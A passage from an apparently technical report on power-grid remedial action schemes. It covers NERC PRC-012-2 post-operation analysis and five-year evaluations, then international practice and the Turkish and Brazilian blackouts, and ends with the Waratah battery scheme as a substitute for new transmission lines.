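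The joint review looked for causes and did not assess compliance with NERC's standards, which WECC's oversight staff may examine separately. WECC and NERC also announced that WECC would visit PacifiCorp and both coordinators in late 2026 to see what they had improved.

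## Analysis after each operation and periodic re-evaluation

When a scheme operates or fails to operate, recordings of the event show how it performed on the real grid. Under R5 of PRC-012-2, the owner has 120 full calendar days to analyse each event, unless the owner and the Reliability Coordinator agree on a different schedule. Under R4, the Planning Coordinator evaluates schemes every five years, including those that have never operated.

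### Four questions after each operation

The analysis has to answer four questions. The table applies them to the plant with two 1,000 MW lines. In this example, line A opens while the plant is exporting 1,400 MW, so the scheme should trip two 200 MW units.

| Question | Satisfactory answer | Example of a deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Did grid conditions properly trigger the scheme? | Line A was open and exports were above 1,000 MW | Line A was healthy, but a loose wire made it look open |
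| Did the scheme respond as designed? | It tripped two units in time | It tripped only one unit, or tripped both too late |
| Was it effective? | The flow on line B fell to 1,000 MW | Each unit was producing only 150 MW, so line B still carried 1,100 MW |
| Did it cause any unintended or harmful effect? | Voltages and flows elsewhere stayed normal | Voltage near the plant fell too low without the two units' reactive power |

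The controller's event records may be enough to show what triggered the scheme and how it responded. Judging its effect on the grid requires measurements from a wider area and often new simulations, so NERC suggests that owners work with their transmission planners. Comparing the measurements with earlier studies is useful even when the scheme succeeds. If studies predicted that voltage would settle at 98% of normal and the recorders show 94%, the scheme may have worked, but the model was too optimistic and could miss a problem at higher flows.

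Failures to operate are harder to notice, because a scheme that does nothing may leave no record. If line A opens at 1,050 MW and the scheme doesn't respond, the 5% overload might not trigger an alarm on a cold day. R5 covers a failure to operate "when expected" but does not specify whose expectation counts. In Wyoming in 2025, PacifiCorp had disarmed the Aeolus scheme and did not expect it to operate, while a neighbouring coordinator still modelled it as operating.

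If several companies own parts of a scheme, each has to take part in the analysis. More companies may now have this duty because FERC approved a wider definition of "Generator Owner" on 1 October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The definition covers owners of inverter-based plants of 20 MVA or more that connect at 60 kV or above.

### What counts as a misoperation

PRC-012-2 requires owners to look for deficiencies, and NERC's glossary defines "misoperation" only for ordinary protection. Texas RE's *Regional Criteria For Analysis, Mitigation and Reporting of Transmission and Generation Protection* (2018), which predates PRC-012-2 taking effect, has a separate definition for RAS. It lists six kinds of misoperation:

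- failing to operate, or operating too late
- operating without the intended trigger
- causing an unintended adverse response on the grid
- failing to relieve the problem
- failing to arm automatically
- failing to reset automatically afterwards.

A scheme can therefore misoperate even if all its equipment works. Texas RE's list of causes includes "planning design error", such as tripping too little generation or relying on a measurement that doesn't capture the dangerous condition.

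Redundancy complicates the counting of misoperations. For ordinary protection, one relay's failure is not a misoperation if another clears the fault correctly and the overall performance is as intended. Texas RE states this rule for protection but not for RAS. For major schemes, a former western standard, WECC's *Protection System and Remedial Action Scheme Misoperation*, counted the failure of one of two equivalent schemes as a misoperation even if the other worked. Power could keep flowing, but the owner had 20 business days to repair or replace the failed scheme or take it out of service.

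PRC-012-2 requires the owner to analyse the event in either case, because the scheme operated. NERC also lists equipment failures among the situations that call for a corrective action plan, so an owner should repair set A even though set B tripped the generators.

Texas RE also excludes some human errors when it counts misoperations of ordinary protection. It does not count a technician accidentally tripping a breaker during a test, but it does count protection failing during a fault because a technician left a test switch in the wrong position a month earlier.

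### The disturbance of 2 July 1996

On 2 July 1996, one of the three 345 kV lines running west from the Jim Bridger plant in Wyoming flashed over to a tree and tripped. A faulty relay then disconnected a healthy parallel line. The plant's scheme detected the loss of both lines and tripped two of the four generating units, as designed. But voltage in southern Idaho kept falling and collapsed about half a minute later. The western grid broke into islands, and about two million customers lost power.

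The scheme triggered correctly, because both lines were open, and it responded as designed. Whether it was effective depends on how its owner defines the problem. The owner could call the operation a success if the purpose was only to keep the plant in step with the grid, but the action was insufficient if the purpose was also to keep voltage up across the region after losing two lines. R5 refers to the problems a scheme "was designed to address", so an owner who stated the purpose narrowly could give four satisfactory answers even after a blackout. The coordinator can prevent this by insisting on a full statement of purpose when it first reviews the scheme.

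NERC and WECC's *NERC Petition for PRC-004-WECC-2 Retirement* (2018) traces the western misoperation rules to two disturbances on consecutive days, in which the same line flashed to a tree and the same equipment misoperated. WECC had concluded that prompt analysis would let operators remove faulty equipment before it misoperated again. Its rules gave operators 24 hours to look for apparent misoperations and protection engineers 20 business days to analyse every operation. If a scheme had misoperated, its owner had to take it out of service within 22 hours.

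R5's limit of 120 days is much longer, so an owner could meet it even if the same fault recurred several times first. NERC and WECC argued that the western rules had become redundant, partly because other standards require operators to assess the grid at least daily while it depends on a single protection system or RAS. Those assessments can limit the danger from a fault that operators know about, but they are less useful when nobody has yet recognised that a scheme misoperated, which is what the 24-hour review was meant to catch.

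### From a deficiency to a repair

An owner that finds a deficiency must report it to the Reliability Coordinator and then submit a corrective action plan within six full calendar months. The same limit applies to deficiencies found by a functional test or the Planning Coordinator's evaluation. The plan lists the actions and their timetable. Under R7, the owner must carry out the plan, update it if anything changes, and tell the Reliability Coordinator when it changes or is completed.

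Suppose line A opens on 10 January 2027 and the scheme trips two units that are producing only 150 MW each. The analysis is due by 10 May. If the owner reports the deficiency that day, the plan is due by 30 November under a literal reading of "six full calendar months".

The owner can fix this by making the controller choose units by their measured output. If the approved design already called for this and a programmer made a mistake, the owner is correcting an error and needs no new review. If the approved design only counted units, the change is a functional modification. CAISO's *PRC-012 Process* (2024), a flow chart for the western coordinator's staff, includes a check for this. An owner that sent in the file on 1 December could wait until the end of April 2028 for the coordinator's reply, almost 16 months after the event.

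Owners can work much faster, and NERC expects operating restrictions to encourage them to do so. If the coordinator holds the plant to 1,000 MW until the repair is finished, the plant's owner may lose up to half its sales. The incentive is weaker if a transmission company owns the controller and someone else sells the power. PRC-012-2 sets no final date for completing repairs, and the owner can change its timetable by notifying the coordinator.

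PRC-004, NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* standard for ordinary protection, is stricter than PRC-012-2 in two ways. It allows 60 days to develop a plan after the owner first identifies a cause, and it requires the owner to consider whether the same correction applies to its other protection systems, including those at other sites. PRC-012-2 does not require this check, so an owner that finds a programming error in one scheme does not have to find out whether it copied the error into another. A coordinator could reasonably ask about this when it receives the plan.

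### The five-year evaluation

Many schemes rarely operate, so their owners would learn little from R5 alone. Under R4, the Planning Coordinator evaluates the scheme by studying the present grid, and NERC expects the evaluation to conclude that the scheme is still effective, needs changes, or is no longer needed.

The two-line scheme could reach any of these outcomes without anyone touching its equipment:

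| Change on the grid | Effect on the scheme | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None that matters | An arming level of 1,000 MW still works | The coordinator confirms the scheme |
| A power station near the receiving city closes, and its reactive power is lost | Losing a line at 950 MW now causes low voltage in the city, but the scheme is unarmed | The owner lowers the arming level |
| A third line opens, also able to carry 1,000 MW | After losing one line, the other two can carry the full 2,000 MW | The owner retires the scheme |

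After the power station closed, the scheme would still pass a functional test at its old settings, so only a new study would reveal the effect of the closure. Retiring an unnecessary scheme also improves safety, because it could trip generators by mistake if left in service.

NERC chose five years to match similar requirements in three other standards, and did not calculate how quickly grid changes make schemes unsound. For a new or functionally modified scheme, the period starts when the Reliability Coordinator approves the scheme. If "five full calendar years" is read literally, the evaluation of a scheme approved in March 2026 would be due by the end of 2031. R4 does not require planners to evaluate a scheme sooner after a major change, but the owner of the two-line scheme could ask for a new study as soon as the power station's closure was announced.

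The first round of evaluations was due by 1 January 2026, but no results or enforcement findings appear to be public. Planning Coordinators must send their results to the scheme's owner, the Reliability Coordinator and affected planners, but they don't have to publish them. The lack of published violations is therefore weak evidence that the evaluations were thorough or even on time. Outsiders could learn a great deal from a count of how many schemes needed changes or retirement, and publishing it wouldn't disclose sensitive details of the grid.

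### How often schemes misoperate

The misoperation rates that regional bodies publish every year do not include RAS. PRC-004 excludes them, and an earlier version of *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* attributed the exclusion to "their inherent complexities". NERC's *Misoperation Information Data Analysis System Data Reporting Instructions* (2023) also tells companies to leave RAS out of the quarterly data that regional bodies use to calculate the rates.

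For ordinary protection, WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives a misoperation rate in the West of 4.55% of operations, the lowest in five years. MRO's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality Outreach and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6% for the Midwest. Incorrect settings caused 88 of the 214 western misoperations, and relay failures caused 30. WECC attributes 57% of the total to human error, including mistakes in settings, logic and design.

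RAS use many of the same relays, and people program them too, so human error is probably a major cause of their failures as well. But the rates are a poor guide to RAS, because the western figure is based on about 4,700 operations in a year, mostly by equipment that protects a single line or transformer. A RAS operates less often, may depend on measurements from several substations, and can fail because the studies behind it were wrong.

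PRC-012-2 does not require owners to report the data needed to calculate a separate misoperation rate for RAS. Owners have to send the coordinator their analysis of an operation only if they found a deficiency, so the coordinator may never learn of successful operations. The coordinator's database does not have to include a scheme's operating history either. Texas RE's 2018 criteria were better in this respect because they had owners report both operations and misoperations every quarter. No continent-wide count of RAS misoperations appears to be public, so nobody outside the industry can tell whether schemes have become more reliable since 2021.

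### What a clean record can prove

Even a complete record would reveal little about a scheme that seldom acts. Suppose a scheme has a probability *p* of failing each time the grid needs it, and the occasions are independent. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*.

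| Correct operations, with no failures | Highest failure probability consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After three successes and no failures, a scheme could still fail more often than it works. If it operates once a year, showing that it fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 years without a failure. Even if the scheme at Jim Bridger had to act on every fault there, at 0.8 faults a week, showing that its failure probability is below one in a thousand would take about 72 years without a failure.

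The bound also assumes that every occasion is equally demanding and that the scheme stays the same. Neither is likely over several decades, since the most severe faults are rare and owners change settings and software. Pooling data from many schemes would help, since 100 schemes with three successes each provide 300 operations. The pooled data could show that the average failure rate is low, but one badly designed scheme among the 100 could easily go unnoticed.

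False trips need a different calculation because a scheme can trip falsely at any time. If it runs for *T* years without a false trip, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T* a year. Ten years without a false trip are therefore consistent with a rate as high as about one every three years.

Engineers who study a single operation closely can learn a lot that a tally of successes and failures leaves out. They can measure how many milliseconds the scheme had to spare, find a channel that failed while its partner worked, and compare the grid's response with the planners' model.

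## Practice outside North America

In North America, PRC-012-2 separates the owner of a scheme from the body that approves it. In the Nordic countries and Turkey, the company that runs the national grid also installs schemes on it, and published accounts describe fewer outside checks. Those accounts and others from Brazil also cover two national-scale blackouts.

### The Nordic countries

Malmer and colleagues surveyed the main users of these schemes in the region and then interviewed them individually. The respondents were the five national grid operators (Energinet in Denmark, Fingrid in Finland, Landsnet in Iceland, Statnett in Norway and Svenska kraftnät in Sweden), two of the three large Swedish regional network companies, the consultancy DNV and the equipment maker Hitachi Energy. The study therefore covers most of the region's large grid companies, but it contains their estimates and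 opinions, not data on how often schemes fail.

EU rules on allocating grid capacity define a "remedial action" as any measure, manual or automatic, that a grid operator applies to maintain operational security. This includes a dispatcher telephoning a power plant to ask it to reduce output, which would not be a RAS under NERC's definition. Malmer and colleagues call the automatic schemes SIPS to avoid this confusion.

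Designs also vary between companies. The study sorted schemes by the problem they address and the action they take. All seven grid companies used schemes that shed load when frequency is unstable, but they had no other combination in common. Svenska kraftnät used 17 combinations. Statnett mostly uses local schemes that respond to a specific event and prevent overloads. Landsnet has used synchronised measurements from across its grid to control equipment for about ten years and reports great improvements, while the other national operators are more hesitant about such wide-area schemes. E.ON, one of the Swedish regional companies, does not currently want schemes in the meshed part of its network, because the result might depend on which of two schemes acted first.

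Svenska kraftnät and Fingrid are both concerned that old schemes may fail to operate, or operate by mistake, as the grid changes around them. Fingrid is dismantling one in northern Finland that no longer suits the grid. Malmer and colleagues add that when documentation is missing, a company may be reluctant to remove a scheme in case it is still vital. The five-year evaluation in PRC-012-2 addresses this problem.

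Few respondents estimate the probability and consequences of failures before they install a scheme, and only Energinet reported a cost-benefit analysis. The study recommends periodic testing of all components, but it does not give the companies' current test intervals or describe a common approval procedure. It also recommends adding every scheme to the common grid model that Nordic RCC, the region's capacity calculator, is developing. Including the schemes in this model would go further than the North American databases, which need not contain models, and would make it easier to search for interactions across borders.

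### CIGRE's working group

Emil Hillberg, a co-author of the Nordic study, leads an international working group on these schemes at CIGRE, an association of power engineers. The group's June 2024 terms of reference, *System Integrity Protection Schemes and the (N-1) criteria*, distinguish schemes for extreme events, such as a storm that destroys a whole corridor, from schemes that operators rely on after the loss of any single element. The second kind lets operators send more power over existing lines, but CIGRE notes that it might require them to revise their reliability policies.

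PRC-012-2 already sets different tests for the two kinds. The working group has a broader task and plans to collect practices for factory tests, maintenance, documentation and control-room displays. It also plans to separate the work of stability experts, who decide what a scheme must do and how fast, from that of the protection engineers who build it.

The group held a tutorial on 24 August 2026. CIGRE's programme lists four cases: a hybrid scheme in South Australia, Norway's large-scale use of schemes to increase capacity, a system-wide scheme in Spain that uses distributed resources, and Brazilian schemes for extreme events. It describes the subjects but gives no results or recommendations. The group's final report is due at the end of 2027, so its advice on how often to test is not yet available.

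### Turkey's regional schemes

Much of Turkey's generation is in the east and most of its demand is in the west, up to 1,300 km away. *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the 400 kV Transmission Network of Turkey* (Iliceto, Akansel and colleagues, 2017) describes three schemes that the national grid company, TEİAŞ, installed to manage the resulting power flows. The first has protected the connection with Bulgaria and Greece since 2010. The other two entered service in autumn 2014, because companies had built power plants in two regions faster than TEİAŞ could build lines.

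In the Eastern Black Sea region, generating capacity rose from about 2,000 MW to 6,000 MW between 2013 and 2015, and only two long 400 kV lines carried the surplus. If one line opens, the other can overload or the region's generators can fall out of step. Studies showed that the scheme generally had to trip generators and reduce imports from Georgia within 300 milliseconds.

The scheme detects the loss of a line in two ways. Substations along the lines send a signal over fibre when a line opens, and the main controller measures how fast the local frequency is rising. In simulations of a lost line, the frequency rose at 1.25 to 2.5 Hz per second during the first tenth of a second, and the scheme acts on any rise faster than 0.75 Hz per second. It uses whichever signal comes first, so a broken fibre link need not disable it. However, both methods run on the same controller, so a programming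 error could affect both.

A backup takes over if the main controller fails or detects a bad input. This avoids the disagreements that can arise between the two sets at Jim Bridger, but the backup may stay idle if the main controller has a fault that its self-checks miss.

The Southern Marmara scheme has no communication channel from one of its two lines, so the controller detects that line's opening indirectly, from a sudden jump in flow on the other line. If flow on the other line averaged at least 850 MW over the previous five seconds, a jump to 1.35 times that average triggers the scheme. If the average was between 650 and 850 MW, the flow has to reach 1.5 times the average. A jump from 900 to 1,300 MW, a ratio of 1.44, would trip generators, but a jump from 700 to 1,000 MW, a ratio of 1.43, would not.

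Before installation, engineers connected the controllers to a real-time simulator, so each trip command changed the simulated grid and the controllers measured the result. The schemes passed every test, including simulated faults, breakers opening at either end of a line, and the frequency and power changes that the schemes respond to.

The simulator could not model the whole network, so the engineers replaced the 154 kV lines with lumped loads and generators. On the real grid, part of the power from a lost 400 kV line moves onto those lower-voltage lines. The simulated jump in flow near Marmara was therefore probably larger than the real one would be, and a threshold set slightly too high could have passed the tests. The settings came from separate planning studies, so the factory tests are mainly evidence about the controllers' logic and speed.

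Iliceto and colleagues report that the two regional schemes have acted correctly many times, within 150 milliseconds, and prevented regional blackouts. They also report that the 2010 scheme acted 26 times in five years and prevented Turkey's separation from the European grid. Most of them work for TEİAŞ or the equipment supplier, and they do not list individual operations or say whether any scheme failed to act. The investigation of the 2015 blackout was less favourable about the 2010 scheme.

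### The blackout of 31 March 2015

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated the blackout with TEİAŞ. According to ENTSO-E's *Report on Blackout in Turkey on 31st March 2015* (2015), four long 400 kV lines in the east-west corridor were out of service that morning. All 16 series capacitor banks were also out of service, which made the corridor less stable. The remaining lines carried 4,700 MW westward. For every hour of the day's plan, TEİAŞ had checked whether losing one element would cause overloads or voltage problems and found none, but it had not run dynamic studies.

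At 09:36 Central European Time, a relay disconnected the most heavily loaded line at about 1,816 A. The line's conductors could carry 2,350 A even in the hottest conditions. Engineers had set the relay lower to match the rating of a switch at one end of the line, but TEİAŞ's operations department did not know about the setting. The generators in the east and west fell out of step, and relays opened the other seven lines within 1.9 seconds. The western half of the country lost 21% of its supply. About a second later, it also separated from the European grid.

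The 2010 scheme shed 377 MW of customer load. ENTSO-E concluded that the scheme lacked the capacity to prevent the separation, because it could shed only about 1,500 MW even at peak load, less than a third of the loss. It was probably also too slow. The designers had allowed it up to two seconds to act, based on slow swings between Turkey and western Europe, but the first line to a neighbouring country opened 1.1 seconds after the last east–west line.

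Underfrequency relays in the west then disconnected about 4,800 MW of load. This briefly stabilised the frequency, but several large power plants disconnected at frequencies at which Turkey's grid code required them to keep running. The system collapsed about 12 seconds after the first line tripped. The relays in the west were designed to disconnect about 7,700 MW, and ENTSO-E attributes the shortfall to the difference between actual and reference load. A display comparing the load connected to the relays in real time with the design value could have shown operators such a gap in advance.

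None of the three schemes that Iliceto and colleagues describe was designed to relieve the national east–west corridor. ENTSO-E suggested that grid operators study whether a dedicated scheme could help on such a corridor by tripping excess generation within 500 to 600 milliseconds. In Turkey, the second line opened 1.6 seconds after the first. ENTSO-E marks that moment as the point of no return, and such a scheme would have acted about a second before it. ENTSO-E did not report simulating such a scheme, and it gave higher priority to preventing such weak conditions.

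A second disturbance came that evening, while operators were still restoring the grid. They had switched off the Black Sea scheme to avoid unnecessary trips. At 18:32 one of the lines it monitors opened, and the two lines from Bulgaria overloaded and tripped. Turkey separated from Europe again for about four minutes.

ENTSO-E's account contradicts itself about what the 2010 scheme did that evening. According to one passage, it shed 980 MW. According to another, it shed nothing although conditions exceeded its thresholds, and investigators could not reliably identify why. If it shed 980 MW, the scheme worked but shed too little. If it shed nothing, it failed to operate and may have had a fault that needed repair. TEİAŞ would have to find out which happened in order to answer the four questions that a North American owner must answer after each operation.

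Turkey had also separated from Europe on 30 March, after a different disturbance, even though the 2010 scheme had time to shed about 1,210 MW. The grid survived that time. The scheme may have prevented other separations, as claimed, but the three in two days show that it did not always succeed.

### Brazil's blackout of 21 March 2018

At 15:48 on 21 March 2018, Brazil lost 27% of its load. According to Instituto Acende Brasil's *Programa Energia Transparente* (2018), the whole north-eastern grid and part of the northern one lost power, and full restoration took six hours.

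The disturbance began on a new line from Belo Monte, a very large hydroelectric plant in the north. MME's *Destaques dos Principais Jornais* (2018), a press digest from Brazil's energy ministry, includes a report that the protection on a circuit breaker had been set for a smaller flow than the line was carrying. The line had been permitted to reach its full capacity of 4,000 MW that same day, after the national grid operator, ONS, judged the initial tests successful. It was carrying about 3,700 MW when the breaker opened. ONS then limited the line to 1,700 MW. In April, the digest listed a headline in which ONS attributed the blackout to human error.

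These press reports explain the breaker's setting and are good evidence of a protection error, but they give no evidence about whether a generator-tripping special protection scheme at Belo Monte failed to act.

The error exposes a weakness in testing a line in stages. If a breaker trips at 3,500 MW, for example, every test up to 3,000 MW will succeed. Before raising the permitted flow, engineers have to compare each protection setting along the path with the new limit. The same comparison in Turkey would have shown that a relay could open a healthy line at a flow well below its conductors' capacity. Both blackouts began with ordinary protection, outside the schemes built to save the grid, and both involved a setting too low for the flow operators allowed.

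After another large blackout, in August 2023, ONS drafted a report that gave each company a numbered list of actions, then replied to the companies' comments (ONS, 2023). ONS told Belo Monte's owner, for example, to explain why two breakers had opened during restoration. When a company objected that Belo Monte could not start restoring its area, partly because the plant's units could not run at the required 300 MW, ONS rejected the objection and asked for a feasibility study and a timetable.

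Brazil has also continued to build new schemes. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, who include engineers from a transmission company, the equipment supplier and ONS, describe one in the north-east that involves 15 transmission companies. The growth of wind power there made the scheme necessary. They tested the communication system that carries its signals across this wide area. Analysing each operation afterwards may require records from all 15 companies.

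### Where other systems are stricter

Some of these practices go further than PRC-012-2. The Black Sea controllers raise an alarm if current flows through a connection that its switches show as open. Such a check might have prevented the 2017 failure in the Northeast, but PRC-012-2 does not require one. The Black Sea scheme also has a second method of detecting an outage, which a single-component test would not necessarily require.

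Brazil is stricter than North America about corrective action. A North American owner writes its own corrective action plan, whereas Brazil's grid operator, ONS, decides what each company must do and can reject its objections. ONS also sees the whole disturbance, so it can assign work to a company whose equipment worsened the event but did not start it. However, a central operator may order something impractical, as Belo Monte's case suggests, so a feasibility study is a sensible first step.

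European investigators were also more open than North American owners, who do not have to publish their analyses of individual operations. ENTSO-E published the Turkish interface scheme's settings and failures within six months of the blackout, so outside engineers can check the conclusions.

There is little evidence that any of these practices makes schemes more reliable. None of these sources gives a misoperation rate comparable with another country's. Even if all 26 operations of Turkey's 2010 scheme had been correct and it had never failed to operate, its probability of failure could still be as high as 11%, by the calculation used for records without failures. The Turkish and Brazilian blackouts don't show whether the practices work either, because each began with a protection setting and spread over a grid very different from North America's.

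North America has the clearest rules on approval and routine testing, as the table shows. "None reported" means the sources give no interval, though a company may well have an internal one.

| System | Who checks a scheme before service | Who tests, and what | Routine test interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | The Reliability Coordinator reviews and approves it | The owner tests every segment | Six years, or twelve for limited impact schemes |
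| Nordic countries | No common procedure reported; Energinet does a cost-benefit analysis | Malmer and colleagues recommend recurrent tests of all components | None reported |
| Turkey | A group of European grid operators oversaw the conditions for connecting to Europe, which included the 2010 scheme; no outside review reported for the regional schemes | TEİAŞ and its supplier describe simulator tests before installation and communication tests on site | None reported |
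| Brazil | ONS took part in the work on the north-eastern scheme; no formal approval procedure reported | ONS, a transmission company and the supplier describe communication tests | None reported |

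## Remedial action schemes in place of new transmission lines

TEİAŞ installed its two regional schemes because companies were building power plants faster than it could build lines. Grid companies elsewhere use remedial action schemes for the same reason. One of the largest, in New South Wales, is built around an 850 MW battery and lets existing lines carry more power to Sydney until a new line opens.

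### How a scheme adds capacity

Suppose three equal lines supply a city, and each can carry 1,000 MW. Under the N-1 rule the city can import only 2,000 MW, because two lines have to carry everything if the third fails. Now suppose a 700 MW battery in the city discharges as soon as a line opens. Imports then fall by 700 MW, so the city can safely import 2,700 MW while all three lines are in service.

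For *n* equal lines that each carry *R*, and a scheme that cuts the flow by *B*, the import limit is:

*F* = the smaller of (*n* − 1)*R* + *B* and *nR*

The second term matters because the lines also have to carry the flow before anything fails. In this example, a 1,500 MW battery would add only 1,000 MW, the capacity that operators had been holding in reserve, and a bigger battery would add no more. A fourth and a fifth line would each add 1,000 MW.

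When the lines carry 2,700 MW in total, losing one leaves each of the other two with 1,350 MW until the battery responds. The lines can carry that load briefly if their limit is thermal, but the battery has far less time to respond if the limit is set by stability.

### The Waratah scheme

Engineers designed much of the network around Sydney to carry power from coal plants in the Hunter Valley. As those plants close, more power has to come from farther away. The *Sydney Ring non-network options assessment*, by the Australian market operator AEMO, put the capacity of the lines from central New South Wales into the Sydney, Newcastle and Wollongong area at about 6,125 MW.

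The Waratah scheme monitors 36 lines. EnergyCo, the state body that oversees the project, explains in *Waratah Super Battery Project begins partial operation as shock absorber* that the controller responds to an outage by signalling the battery to discharge and "paired" generators to reduce their output. The paired generators keep supply and demand in balance. Without them, the battery's extra power would raise the frequency, and the generators that reduced output in response might be in places where that did little to relieve the overloaded lines.

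The battery's owner, Akaysha Energy, guarantees the scheme at least 700 MW for two hours. If each megawatt from the battery took one megawatt off the critical lines, the scheme could add about 700 MW of transfer capacity, or 11% of the earlier figure. This estimate is rough because the real gain depends on which line fails and how its power spreads over the others.

The existing lines also needed physical work. Transgrid, which runs the state's high-voltage grid, lists the upgrades in its *Waratah Super Battery enabling works factsheet*. New equipment in 40 switch bays at 22 substations raised the ratings of 25 lines, and four lines gained ground clearance. This work raises *R* in the formula.

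The extra capacity isn't available in all conditions. RenewEconomy's *Regulator approves payments for world’s biggest “shock absorber” battery* reports that Akaysha must hold the full 700 MW ready between 5 am and sunset. Paul McArdle, who follows the Australian market closely, suggests in WattClarity's *Recapping operations at Waratah BESS (including enablement for SIPS) … to August 2025* (2025) that the scheme helps only with thermal limits, and only when no lines are out. He asked readers to correct him if he was wrong.

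### Testing and staged release

Transgrid enabled the scheme at 17:58 on 1 August 2025 with half of the guaranteed battery capacity. Akaysha meanwhile raised the battery's output in steps, with tests at each "hold point" before the next increase.

| Date | Event | Battery capacity committed to the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | Transgrid enables the scheme | 350 MW |
| 10 October 2025 | The battery first discharges at 850 MW | 350 MW |
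| Later in October 2025 | One transformer fails and Akaysha switches off another | 350 MW |
| June 2026 | The second transformer returns, making 700 MW available | 350 MW |
| 9 September 2026 | The battery discharges 701 MW, apparently as a test | 350 MW |
| 28 September 2026 | Akaysha announces full commercial operation | 700 MW |

The Waratah Super Battery has three large transformers and needs two of them to deliver 700 MW. According to RenewEconomy's *Waratah Super Battery to take another revenue haircut*, the third was meant to keep the scheme at full capacity during an outage. Energy-Storage.News' *'Catastrophic failure' of transformer at Waratah Super Battery* reports that the hold-point tests revealed problems in two transformers. All three came from the same manufacturer. With only one spare, the scheme could not stay at full capacity when a fault in one transformer also cast doubt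 on another.

One benefit of staged release here was that the loss of two transformers did not remove capacity the grid already depended on, because operators were counting on only 350 MW. Akaysha kept the commitment at 350 MW after the second transformer returned in June. Energy-Storage.News' *Akaysha Energy’s Waratah Super Battery in Australia returns to 700MW* reports that the company used the other 350 MW for ordinary trading.

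The 701 MW discharge, which Energy-Storage.News judged consistent with a test of the full service, is good evidence about the battery but little evidence of whether the controller would recognise the loss of each of the 36 lines, or whether the paired generators would cut their output in time. The regulator's accounts include a 2026 payment for a "PG Test", presumably of the paired generators, but no results appear to be public. Transgrid installed a second communication path to one of those generators, Metz Solar Farm. Transgrid's *2026 Non-contestable Adjustment Proposal* (2026) attributes A$0.9 million of extra cost to problems such as unexpected rock along the cable route.

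### Cost and lead time

The case for relying on a scheme instead of a line assumes that the scheme costs less, is ready sooner and will seldom have to act, and that tests have shown it works. The table compares the cost and timing of Waratah with those of three Queensland options in AEMO's *Draft 2025 Electricity Network Options Report* (2025). None of the Queensland options would supply Sydney, so they indicate only the scale of the costs.

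| Project | Capacity | Cost | Cost per MW | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waratah scheme | 700 MW guaranteed | A$617 million in payments | A$0.88 million | About 3.5 years to half service, over 4.5 to full |
| New double-circuit line from Ross to Nebo | 1,100 MW | A$1,790 million | A$1.63 million | 10 years |
| New and rebuilt lines around Gladstone | 2,600 MW | A$1,812 million | A$0.70 million | 3 years |
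| Second circuit from Stanwell to Broadsound | 350 MW northward | A$203 million | A$0.58 million | 4 years |

AEMO's estimates could be wrong by 30% for Gladstone and 50% for the other two. The scheme is much quicker than the long new line and, on the central estimate, cheaper per megawatt. If the line cost half that estimate, though, it would be slightly cheaper per megawatt than the scheme. The scheme has no clear advantage in cost or time over adding a circuit to an existing route, so planners should look for cheap upgrades before they choose a scheme.

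The costs also cover different periods. Waratah's figure comes from the energy regulator AER's *Aggregated schedule of payments for the components of the Waratah Super Battery* (2026), which lists payments up to 2030–31, whereas a line lasts for decades. The payments for 2027–28 are A$139.7 million, or about A$200,000 for each of the 700 MW. If the owner of the Ross–Nebo line spread its cost over 40 years at 6% interest, each megawatt would cost about A$108,000 a year before maintenance. Using a scheme in this way makes sense for a few years but becomes expensive if the line is never built.

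The controller accounts for a small part of Waratah's cost. *Waratah Super Battery*, a consultants' review by Clarke, Ozsvath and Doherty (2023), examined a forecast of A$254.8 million for the network works and control system. The control system made up A$19.3 million of this, with labour and indirect costs listed separately. A scheme that trips existing generators needs no battery and can be much cheaper, although its owner has to account for the output lost each time it acts.

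The total has changed several times since the AER first set it at A$705.2 million, and delays to the battery account for most of the reduction. The AER remade two of its decisions in October 2026, so the total may have changed again.

Waratah took less time than a new transmission line usually does, but it was still late. The state announced it in early 2022 to avoid an expected shortfall against its energy security target in 2025–26. The scheme provided half its capacity for most of that year, but full service began almost three months after the year ended. The alternative, a 500 kV line of about 100 km called the Hunter Transmission Project, was not ready either. Energy-Storage.News' *Akaysha Energy’s ‘giant shock absorber’ Waratah Super Battery switched on in Australia* reported in August 2025 that the state hoped to finish the line by early 2028.

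### How often a scheme has to act

In the three-line example, the scheme needs to act only when a line fails while imports are above 2,000 MW. If each line fails twice a year and imports are that high 10% of the time, the scheme acts 0.6 times a year on average, which most people would call rare.

If the capacity added by a remedial action scheme is valuable, people will use it. New solar farms may connect because the lines can now carry their output, and demand in the city may grow. If imports exceed 2,000 MW half the time, the scheme acts three times a year. A grid company therefore can't count on both heavy use of the new capacity and a scheme that is rarely needed.

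Success with one scheme also encourages planners to build others. Suppose a region builds ten like this one, which together act 30 times a year, and each has a 1% chance of failing whenever it is needed. One of the ten would fail about every three years, while a single scheme used as little as the planners first expected would fail about once in 167 years. Someone would also have to check the 45 possible pairs of schemes for adverse interactions.

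### Failure on a more heavily loaded grid

A scheme's failure is more dangerous because operators have already used the margin that would have protected the grid without it.

| What happens | Imports of 2,000 MW, no scheme | Imports of 2,700 MW, relying on the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| One line fails | The other two carry 1,000 MW each | The other two carry 1,000 MW each after the battery acts |
| One line fails and the battery delivers half its power | Not applicable | The other two carry 1,175 MW each |
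| One line fails and the battery does nothing | Not applicable | The other two carry 1,350 MW each |
| A second line then trips | The last line carries 2,000 MW | The last line carries 2,700 MW if the battery still does nothing |

When operators rely on the scheme, an ordinary single outage that would otherwise need no urgent action becomes an emergency if the battery fails, and they may have only minutes to reduce the flow. Testing makes such an emergency less likely but doesn't restore the lost margin.

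Operators also have more to monitor with a remedial action scheme than with a new line. A line's limit depends mainly on its equipment, the weather and the state of nearby lines. Waratah's contribution also depends on the battery's charge, the output of the paired generators and the communication links. If a transformer fails, operators may have to reduce the permitted flow by hundreds of megawatts at short notice. Waratah's guaranteed energy lasts only two hours at 700 MW, so operators have to find another remedy before it runs out. The Aeolus scheme, which supports wind exports from Wyoming, showed that it is dangerous for control rooms to disagree about what a scheme will do.

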